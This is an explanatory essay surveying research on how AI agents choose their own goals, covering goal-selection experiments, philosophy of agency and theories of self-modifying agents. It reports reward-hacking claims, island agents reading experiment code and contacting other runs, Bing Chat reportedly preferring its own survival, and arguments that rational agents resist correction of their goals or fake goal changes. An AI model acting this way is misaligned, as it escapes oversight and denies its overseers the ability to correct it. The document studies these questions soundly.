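Small changes in the prompt, such as using different examples, can alter an agent's goals. Colas and colleagues replaced the 11 simple example goals in ChatGPT's prompt with 11 more elaborate ones, such as finding out whether a key holder has anything on it. The agent then discovered a wider range of goals, and more of them combined several actions.

An instruction in English is less precise than a formula, because the model has to interpret words such as "interesting" and "diverse". Its training shapes that interpretation, and so acts as a second, unwritten preference. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw the effects of both the instruction and the training in an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, that could read and write files and set its own tasks. The agent explored the files around it only when the prompt told it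 to be curious, and even then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

When the agent chose its own tasks over many runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choice of these standard programming exercises to their frequency in the model's training data. Some of the repetition occurred because the agent kept its memory in a file and could propose a task again in the next run if it had not recorded it there. Telling it to record each task with its actions and outcome produced the most varied goals. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run, but it did not save the request and soon returned to its usual kinds of task.

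The study was small and reported no measurements, and its model was far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. Better models may choose more varied tasks and keep better records, but the prompt would still influence them. Nachkov and colleagues say that any system prompt, however vague, constrains an agent's goals. One way to test this influence is to remove most of the prompt. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is this machine playing?* by running some agents without a file that described them as curious and easily bored. When a language model proposes goals, the designer still supplies the instruction and its examples, and chooses both a model trained on human writing and the method of deciding what counts as success.

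## What language models choose when no goal is set, 2025 and 2026

A language model produces nothing until it receives some text, so researchers can only limit how much that text says about what to do. Nachkov and colleagues told their agent to choose its own task. Another group let models choose from a list of six goals. Cloos and colleagues put models on a simulated island without mentioning any goals.

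### An agent told to set itself a task

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent on Qwen3-4B with a fixed step for choosing a task in every run. The program passes anything the user has written to the model, then adds a short instruction to generate a task. If the user has made a request, the model may refine, change or replace it. The model then works on the task by repeatedly planning, running code and reading the results.

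The agent was better at solving tasks than at choosing them. Nachkov and colleagues suspect nobody had trained the model to generate tasks, and they plan to train agents to do so. They were looking for an agent whose behaviour seems unlimited despite the limits of its program, so that it appears to choose its own goals.

The agent could also find the files that controlled it and answer questions about "the agent" in that code. It failed when the researchers asked it about itself, apparently because it did not recognize that the code was its own.

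### Six potions

Nachkov and colleagues did not compare their agent with people, who can be repetitive too. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people by giving the models the alchemy game that 175 students had played in the 2024 study of latent learning progress.

Each student practised each of the six potions twice before the rounds of free choice. After those rounds, the students took a test with four attempts at each potion. Nobody had told them about the test or offered them anything extra for learning the recipes, so those who learned all six did so largely for their own reasons.

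The researchers turned the game into text and ran it 50 times on each of five models. One of these, Centaur, is a model that its developers trained on psychology experiments to predict what people do. At every step, the model could read the full record of earlier rounds. To measure how varied the choices were, the researchers used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of free choices that went to potion $i$. $H$ is 0 if a player always picks the same potion, and about 1.79 if the player picks all six equally often. The table gives averages.

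| Player | Repeated the last goal | Chose an easy (two-ingredient) potion | Variety of goals ($H$) | Success in free rounds | Success in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 61% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 62% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 88% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
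| Centaur | 35% | 63% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found the recipe for one easy potion and kept making it. Its median score in the test was 17 per cent, about what a player who knew one recipe out of six would get.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but less successful. In every run, it chose the first potion on the list most often. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so a player who never repeated a failed recipe would find the right one within 24 attempts. In at least half of its runs, Claude made no potion in 144 rounds, so it must have been repeating failed recipes. Its 62 per cent for easy potions resembles the human result only in aggregate, because individual runs were mostly all or nothing, probably depending on which potion came first.

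Gemini was a partial exception. It repeated goals and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it was the only model that rotated through all six potions about as often as people. But its choices were somewhat less varied than people's, and its performance varied less across runs. Many people also tested recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, which Gemini rarely did.

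A model can match the human average without its individual runs resembling any particular person. The researchers therefore plotted each person and each run as a point, using their scores as coordinates, and measured the distance to the nearest person. Runs of every model, including Gemini, were typically further from the nearest person than people were from one another (*p* < 0.002).

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as a sign of reward hacking, or exploiting an easy way to earn positive feedback. This seems too strong, because the prompt described a game in which players create potions, and GPT-5 created potions. But the wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because a later model, GPT-5.4, still repeated its last goal 84 per cent of the time, often without success, when it played the students' own version through a web browser.

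GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum. In a further experiment, the researchers told three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. This made the models better at the game, but it did not consistently make their choices more like people's. GPT-5 succeeded in 99 per cent of free rounds and scored 32 per cent in the test, but it repeated its last goal even more often than before, 98 per cent of the time. Qwen's repetition rate fell from 94 to 69 per cent, and Gemini's fell from 53 to 30 per cent, well below the human figure.

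The researchers also told the same three models to answer as a university student taking part for course credit. This barely changed how GPT-5 and Qwen played. Gemini overshot the human rate, rotating through all the potions about ten times a game, while people did so about twice.

Changing the names had a larger effect on Claude. When the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "arch" and "tuck", Claude's success in free rounds rose from 7 to 45 per cent, but it still repeated its last goal 96 per cent of the time.

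In another task, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal and lost their progress if they switched to another kind. People tend to persist too long in this task. Gemini and Qwen persisted about as long as people, GPT-5 persisted longer, and Centaur gave up too early. Claude changed its goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The human data were already public, so Gemini may have been trained on them.

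The potion experiment shows that a model can know a great deal about human interests and still choose goals quite differently from people. It does not directly test how well models judge what people find interesting, which is the ability OMNI relies on, and newer models have since replaced most of the models in the experiment.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues gave an agent more room for invention than a list of six potions allows. They connected Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The agent, called Eko, receives a text description of every object's position, size and colour. It can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire. The researchers did not tell the agents that new cubes appear if the rock lands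 hard enough.

Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours alone on a copy of the island. Every hour, the program put the objects back and started a new conversation. The agent kept only its own files, including a log of what it had done and a file of techniques and facts.

The agents all started in the same way but spent their time very differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. One agent never climbed anything and spent nearly every hour laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Another bowled with the rock and found a way to "wear" the ring by placing it at the starting point, stepping off the edge of the island, and reappearing inside the ring.

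Cloos and colleagues draw on theories of play by Johan Huizinga, Roger Caillois, Gordon Burghardt and others to identify four signatures of play in this behaviour, including made-up, unnecessary rules, repetition with variation, and make-believe. As an example of unnecessary rules, one agent placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to circle it by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. The picture-maker varied a repeated activity when it looked through its earlier pictures for a shape it had not yet made. In a case of make-believe, one agent laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood where the hour hand should point.

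The fourth signature is that the agents pursued activities for their own sake and were ready to change or drop their goals. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) describes an agent whose tower collapsed. The agent arranged three of the fallen blocks, called the result "Hubris", and did not rebuild the tower.

In its 22nd hour, another agent wrote a program to juggle two cubes by catching and rethrowing each in turn. The program reported that all ten cycles had succeeded, and the agent recorded this in its memory and built a "Juggler's Monument". It then tried fifty cycles, and the program reported that all fifty had succeeded in 2.4 seconds. The agent pointed out that this contradicted the time needed for a single throw, which takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down at the speed the program used. It worked out that, after the first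 real catches, the program had been grabbing each cube again almost as soon as it let go. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

No score depended on the record, so the agent gained nothing by cancelling it. However, the researchers had given every agent a template for its knowledge file, with instructions to separate what it has verified from what it suspects, correct false beliefs immediately, and note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. Antonio Norelli, one of the researchers, says in Infobae that Eko has quite a scientific attitude, but the researchers had prescribed such an attitude in the template.

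### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave the agents an hour for each of four tasks and compared them with thirteen agents new to the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents and two of the new ones built more than two five-block towers, although the island starts with only enough cubes for two. Three experienced agents and more than half of the new ones failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

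Nobody had retrained the model, so the agents could improve only through their files. To check this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files and then ran the agent five times on each task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers instead of six, and its results on the other tasks did not change.

The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this note, the agent built taller towers. The agent that made pictures had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never climbed in the later tests either. Another agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

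Some agents discovered a technique that the researchers did not know was possible. A block thrown mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and goes much higher. One agent predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, and confirmed it. When the researchers deleted the technique from another agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire instead of one minute. But it put more objects on the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to carrying them there. The researchers had used another language model, OpenAI's Codex, to write the island's code, and Codex had added the rule that thrown blocks pick up the thrower's speed, which the researchers had not asked for.

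These tests are good evidence that the skills were stored in the written notes, although the researchers edited the files of only three agents. They are weaker evidence for the benefits of play, because the comparison group had no experience of the island. Agents that had spent thirty hours on assigned exercises might have learned as much as those that played, or more.

### What kept the agents going

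Nathan Cloos, who led the project, says in Infobae that the team wanted as few restrictions as possible. The agents still needed help to stay active. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Some agents answered with a single full stop and did nothing for a while, which the researchers classify as resting. The researchers had found that without hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops.

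The hourly resets may also have contributed to the variety. After each one, an agent's buildings were gone and it had a list of what it had already done, which would encourage it to try something else.

The researchers also restricted what the agents could choose to do. In early runs, agents read the code that defined the island, or found and interacted with other runs. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then cut off access to everything except the island and the model. Without that restriction, some agents might have spent their thirty hours studying the experiment.

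The file describing Eko as curious and easily bored was the most obvious influence on its activities, so Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without it. They also replaced the system prompt, which had called Eko a being living in its world, with one that gave little more than the location of its files and the island's web address. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

This suggests that Opus 4.7 does not need a description of a curious character to behave this way. But the five agents kept the memory templates and all other settings. Five runs could also be too few to detect a moderate difference, especially since the comparison used a fixed list of activities.

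Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The researchers ran five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all with the file about curiosity. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the software may explain part of the difference.

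Telling an agent to be curious can still affect what it does, as it did for the much weaker Qwen3-4B agent of Nachkov and colleagues. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the setting also matters. In the alchemy game, it kept choosing the first potion on the list. On the island, where it spent ten hours with the file about curiosity, it showed all four signatures of play, though less strongly than Opus 4.7. Another Claude model rated these signatures by adding up the scores of all the episodes it found, so an agent that did more could score higher.

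### Whether the agents were playing

Cloos and colleagues describe how the agents behave, but say they have not identified the mechanisms behind the behaviour or explained how it arose. They argue that it can't just be a replay of training examples, because the island was new and what the agents learned there helped them later. This shows that the agents learned about the island, but it does not explain why they chose bowling, mandalas and constellations, all of which people had written about before.

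In ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a report by Czech television, Cloos argues that because Eko's play improves its later performance, it shares some basic causal mechanisms with the play of people and animals. The tests support the narrower claim that activity on the island had a similar benefit, but activities with similar benefits can have different causes.

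Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but told *MIT Technology Review* that she wanted more evidence of the cognitive functions behind the behaviour, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*. She accepted that the models might be playing, but did not think the paper had shown that they were.

In all three studies, the designers still supply the model, the list or world it chooses from, its memory system, and the prompts that make it choose and continue.

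## Whether goals drawn from human text belong to the agent

The model behind the island agents learned about bowling, mandalas and constellations from human writing, so one might conclude that these were not the agents' own goals. This objection combines the question of whose goal it is with the separate question of whether the agent has a goal at all, or only produces text and movements that make it look as if it does.

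A goal could belong to the model, the trained network that also runs many other conversations. It could belong to the character the model portrays, such as the curious island-dweller Eko. It could belong to the deployed system, which includes the model, its memory files and the program that keeps prompting it. Or it could belong to the people whose writing the model learned from.

### Characters and the model that plays them

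*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that only the character a language model plays can appear to have goals. The model predicts text, and a developer turns it into a conversational agent by adding an opening text that describes a character and then alternating the model's output with the user's. The model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper attributes this to the training text, in which most of the characters who say "I" are human and want to live.

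They compare this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a model doesn't pick one and just gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, they say, the model never settles on one character, though the range of possible characters narrows during the conversation. They say the model itself has no goals, "not even simulated versions".

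Researchers could run the same check on an agent that has just put one block on another by having it continue from that point many times. If some continuations ended in a tower and others in a circle of blocks, the agent would not yet have settled on either. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid the problem in the guessing game by recording the object in a hidden note. A written plan could similarly commit the agent to a goal.

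Shanahan and colleagues' argument concerns models trained only to predict text. They accept that reinforcement learning may blur the distinction between model and character, and the assistants on the island had a great deal of further training. The comparison with acting is also limited, because an actor playing a thief has goals of his own, such as earning a living, which explain why he is on stage. If whatever plays the character has no such goals, it is harder to say what makes the character's goals less than real. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference "starts to look a little moot" once the role-played actions affect the world.

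### Goals as the best explanation

Interpretationism, as described in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. What lies behind the behaviour does not matter, and the system need not be conscious or intelligent. On this view, an agent that spends an hour trying one route after another up the Spire wants to reach the top if that is the best explanation of its behaviour.

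In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. Even if they are right, an agent's behavior still needs an explanation, and that explanation could include a goal, since a cat can want to get up a tree without meaning anything by any words.

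A more serious objection is that behaviour can be a poor guide to what produces it. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether something is an agent requires looking at its architecture as well as its behaviour. In the ELLM experiments, the version of the agent that could not read its goals explored about as well as the version that could, so an interpretationist who considered only their behaviour would credit both with the same goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that models meet key conditions in philosophers' theories of representation.

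### Functional free will

The philosopher Christian List extends this approach from goals to free will. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions:

1. The system is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It sometimes has alternative courses of action to choose from.
3. It has causal control, meaning that its intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not act as it did, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would.

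A computer program can meet the second condition even if its code is deterministic. The full electrical state of an agent's hardware might allow only one next step, but the same beliefs, goals and surroundings are compatible with many such states, some of which lead to climbing and others to building. List argues that the level of beliefs and goals is the one that matters for choice, in people as well as machines.

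Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, applied these conditions in 2025 to Voyager, the Minecraft agent that uses GPT-4, and to an imaginary assassin drone. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he argues that the only viable way to explain either is to assume it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will, and does not claim that such agents are conscious or that their intentions alter physical causal chains.

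Voyager seems to pass the test of causal control. If GPT-4 had proposed collecting sand instead of cactus, it would have written a different program, and the agent would have done something else. But explaining Voyager's behavior may not require supposing that it wants anything, since anyone who has read its prompt can predict that it will next try something new that suits its equipment. Martela could reply that expecting GPT-4 to follow an instruction already treats it as an agent.

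One objection List considers is that a chess computer might count as free on his conditions, because it seems to choose the best of many moves. He replies that we should attribute free will to a system only when doing so explains it better than the alternatives, and a chess program can be explained more simply as a rule that turns each position into the next. Another objection is that present systems act only when prompted, as the island agents often did. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. This comparison addresses whether a system can be an agent if it is sometimes inactive, but it doesn't address the concern that someone else sets it going.

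The conditions also don't specify where goals must come from. List deliberately does not require an agent to control everything that shaped its preferences, because no human does. An agent could therefore have functional free will and still pursue somebody else's goal, just as a courier can choose her route and control her van while the delivery remains her customer's project. Martela says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List conflates functional autonomy with something more demanding.

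### The people who wrote the text

The goals may belong to the people who wrote the text. Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers, which pass on content but cannot create any. They defend it up to a point, arguing that even a model's new sentences may inherit their meaning from human ones. By a similar argument, a model that proposes building a tower would only be passing on the aims of people who wrote about towers.

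Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for this idea, which is that models can introduce new names for things. The island agent that tried to hop from cube to cube around its monument called the monument the "Cathedral" and the eight cubes "sentinels". Human writers supplied the words and the idea of an obstacle course, but none of them ever had an aim concerning those eight cubes. Lederman and Mahowald point out that one could explain such cases by supposing that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the link to human writers, arguing that a model's use of a name does not continue a human chain of communication, although its output can still be meaningful. Human writers also wanted incompatible things, so something other than their writing has to explain why an agent pursues one of their aims and not another.

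### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model's preferences changed every time someone asked about them, it would make little sense to say that it had any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 language models were consistent, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

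They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, it divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a rival outcome has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, then $d$ is 1 and the language model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most of the choices, the preferences fit a single ranking.

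Larger models had firmer and more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense and are not just parroting.

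The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers are not random, but the method partly hides the effects of presentation. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent, because it would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swapped the order. In the alchemy game, where the potions stayed in one order throughout a run, the same habit would look like a strong preference for one potion. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' answers to questions about cultural attitudes varied a great deal with the format of the question.

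Coherence also doesn't show whether the preferences are the model's own. A well-drawn character in a novel has coherent preferences, and a model that had absorbed a ranking most people share would also give coherent answers. The models in this experiment only stated their preferences and didn't have to act on them.

### Four tests of ownership

People take their goals from others too. A woman who decides to run a marathon didn't invent the race or choose its length, and she may have got the idea from a magazine, but the goal is still hers. Relational accounts of autonomy even hold that people need others to learn to govern themselves. We therefore can't conclude that a goal isn't an agent's own just because it came from other people's words.

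Whether the marathon is her own goal depends more on what happens after she adopts it than on where she got the idea. She still wants to run it when a friend asks about it in different words. Training may lead her to aim for a faster time or a shorter race. She can give it up if her mother falls ill. Her sister, who read the same magazine, may take up the cello instead. Each of these observations suggests a test for AI agents.

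An agent's own goal should survive a change of prompt that gives no reason to drop it. Some habits of language models do survive such changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still repeated itself when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions in their game with acrobatic moves. Its particular goals seem less stable. The researchers used ten versions of the game with the potions in different positions, and the model's favourite depended on which potion came first. In the island experiment, removing the description of a curious character made no clear difference to the range of activities. But those were new runs, so they could not show whether an agent halfway through a project would have kept to it if its instructions had changed.

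The agent's own experience should be able to change the goal. In its third hour, one island agent confirmed that throwing the rock produces extra cubes. In the fourth, it spelled its name with 31 cubes, although the island starts with only 12. The discovery made the project possible, but it may not be why the agent wanted to do it. The agent that made pictures on the ground never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that the others used to climb, which may be why it kept to pictures. When Cloos and colleagues edited some agents' files, the agents' skills changed, but this was measured on assigned tasks, so it does not show that experience changes goals. Researchers could test that by correcting the picture-making agent's notes on jumping and seeing whether it began to climb in its free time.

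It is harder to establish whether an agent drops a goal for a reason. In its fifth hour, the agent that had spelled its name threw the ring too hard and lost it in the ocean. It then announced that it would "pivot to something achievable and meaningful" and built a heart in memory of the ring. The announcement seems to give a reason, but without the ring the agent had to stop throwing anyway. Researchers could run a better test, based on List's idea of difference-making, by restarting the agent many times from the moment before the throw and leaving the ring on land in half the runs. If the agent usually kept throwing when it still had the ring, then the loss made it stop. Even then, the agent would have dropped the goal because it was impossible, which is easier than judging that a possible goal is not worth pursuing.

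The last test is whether separate copies of the same agent come to pursue different goals. It is the weakest of the four, since two people can adopt the same goal and both own it. Molinaro and colleagues found little variation between runs of the same model, but the thirteen island agents began identically and developed very different projects. Copies can also diverge by chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. To test whether the differences depended on what each agent had done and learned, researchers could swap the files of a climber and the picture-maker. If the projects moved with the files, they would belong to the deployed system rather than the model, which is the same in both agents.

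## Agents that revise their own motives, from 2003

An agent can switch projects without changing what makes it prefer some projects to others. Suppose the agent in the room with the lever, the blocks and the screen of static could edit its own program. To get better at what it already pursues, it could rewrite its methods, for example by finding a steadier way to stack blocks. It could also rewrite its goal generator to draw goals from its recent near misses instead of the whole list, while still favouring goals on which it is making progress. If it rewrote its drive to favour novelty over progress, however, it would change what it pursues.

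Most arguments about such changes concern an agent's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. In these arguments, the agent usually represents this goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events. A drive can also be a final goal. If a program chose all its actions to maximize its learning progress over its lifetime, learning progress would be its final goal, and the towers it built would be means to it.

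Learning alone does not count as self-modification here. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a Q-learning program always follows the same rule, even though experience changes which action it picks in a given situation.

### Rewriting by proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The program starts with one part that deals with the world, which could be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. Its code also contains axioms describing the hardware, the program itself, the surroundings as far as the designer knows them, and a utility function. Typically this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

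$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $T$ is the last one and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$.

The proof searcher works through pairs, each with a new program and an attempted proof. It looks for a proof that switching to the new program now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

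If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so a rewrite has to beat the prospect of finding a better one later. Similarly, a woman selling her house should refuse the first offer, even if it is more than the house is worth to her, if she expects to do better by waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial proof searcher.

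He gives several examples of what such a machine might do. If its fridge is empty at 8:00 in the evening and the shops close at 8:30, it may not have time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying home. If it will run for a hundred years, it may spend ten of them building faster hardware. In a world that rewards repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete its proof searcher because running it wastes time.

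The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. For example, a machine whose utility function counted tall towers might adopt a quicker way of counting them. It would not adopt a utility function that rewarded watching static, because it could hardly prove that this would lead to more towers.

Requiring proof is also the design's main weakness. Any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must pass up improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. A real computer must also pass up those whose proofs take too long to find. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable version was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems it describes test their changes instead of proving that they help.

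### Why an agent would keep its final goal

Under Schmidhuber's rule, a system uses its old goal to evaluate the new one. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that almost any advanced system would do this, whatever its design. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published 2008) lists protecting one's utility function among the "drives" of such systems. A drive here is a tendency that will appear unless something counteracts it, rather than a standing preference among goals.

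His argument depends on the agent's foresight. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests it burn them instead. If the agent accepted, its future self would work against what it now cares about. An agent that can predict this will refuse, because it judges the change by its current goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity, and repeats the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. The argument applies only to final goals. An agent whose final goal is to build tall towers will stop collecting blocks if it finds a better way to build towers.

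Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it. It might discard part of its utility function if storing that part used more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a defeated military system would accept a partly changed goal if the alternative was destruction. In all these cases the change serves the agent's present goal, so they fit Schmidhuber's rule.

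A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies questions whether an agent would really change its goal to win trust, and suggests that it would more likely keep the old goal secretly and pretend to have changed. Bostrom's example, however, assumes that the agent's partners can verify the change, and the pretense would not fool anyone who could read the agent's code.

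### Three ways to score the same offer

Suppose the agent in the room has building tall towers as its final goal and scores a point for each. An engineer offers to replace this goal with watching static, at a point an hour. If the agent keeps its goal, it will build 10 towers in the time it has left. If it accepts, it will build only 2, perhaps to prop up the screen, and will watch static for 100 hours. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

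| How the agent scores the future | Keep the goal | Accept the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, predicting how the rewrite will change its behaviour | 10 | 2 | Refuse |
| By whatever goal it will then have | 10 | 100 | Accept |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will go on behaving as before | 10 | 10 | No preference |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents realistic, hedonistic and ignorant, and prove a theorem about each. Let $u_0$ be the agent's present utility function, $u_k$ the one it will have after $k$ more steps, and $h_k$ everything that has happened by then. In slightly simplified form, the realistic agent maximizes the first of these sums and the hedonistic agent the second:

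$$V_{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u_0(h_k)\right] \qquad V_{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u_k(h_k)\right]$$

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so neither sum can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The hedonistic agent can reach this maximum by adopting a utility function that always returns 1, a goal it cannot fail. Static is only one of many easy goals it would accept. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it make this change. Afterwards the program has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score.

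The ignorant agent is in danger for another reason. It expects to behave as before whatever it does to itself, so it ignores the effects of a rewrite when choosing what to do and may damage itself by accident.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version will act as well as the original, as measured by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. They concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since it maximizes the same quantity they use to judge it. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of this kind, however it chooses between equally good options, whereas an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a definite gain.

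The guarantee holds for perfectly rational agents that know the consequences of each rewrite. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents with limited rationality. If such an agent accepts a bad rewrite by mistake, it makes its next decision with worse judgment.

Even if it is perfectly rational, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they got the original wrong. It may also stop itself from exploring, because trying uncertain actions often lowers the reward it expects. An agent might therefore lose curiosity that an engineer added to some other final goal, whereas an agent whose final goal was learning would have a reason to keep exploring.

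The theorems show that advanced agents with one kind of value function will protect their goals, while those with another kind will abandon theirs as soon as they can. In these models, the designer chooses the value function. Even when the hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, it judges the rewrite by a rule it did not write.

### Can an agent outgrow its goal?

In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), Totschnig disputes the common conclusion that an artificial agent can never rationally change its final goal, and so can never be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. He argues that this conclusion, drawn from the argument for goal preservation, rests on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values.

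The philosopher Pär Segerdahl, summarizing the reply on The Ethics Blog, takes Totschnig's most important point to be that a goal has meaning only within its domain. The goal of taking a passenger safely to her destination makes sense in road traffic, but it gives a car no guidance about anything else. An agent with a general understanding of the world would have to work out what its goal meant in situations its designers never considered, and might change the goal in the process. The argument holds only if a general agent must interpret its final goal and interpreting a goal can amount to changing it.

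An agent plausibly has to interpret its goal if words or learned concepts define it. "Tall towers" is clear in a room with five blocks, but outside, the agent would have to decide whether a chimney, a radio mast or a pile of sand counts. Interpretation seems less necessary if a fixed test defines the goal. A test that reads a number from a counter will return a number anywhere in the universe, even if the result makes little sense. According to Segerdahl, Totschnig thinks an AI turning the universe into paper clips is inconceivable, because its goal would lose its meaning long before it finished. This seems too strong, since an object made from an asteroid could still meet the definition of a paper clip.

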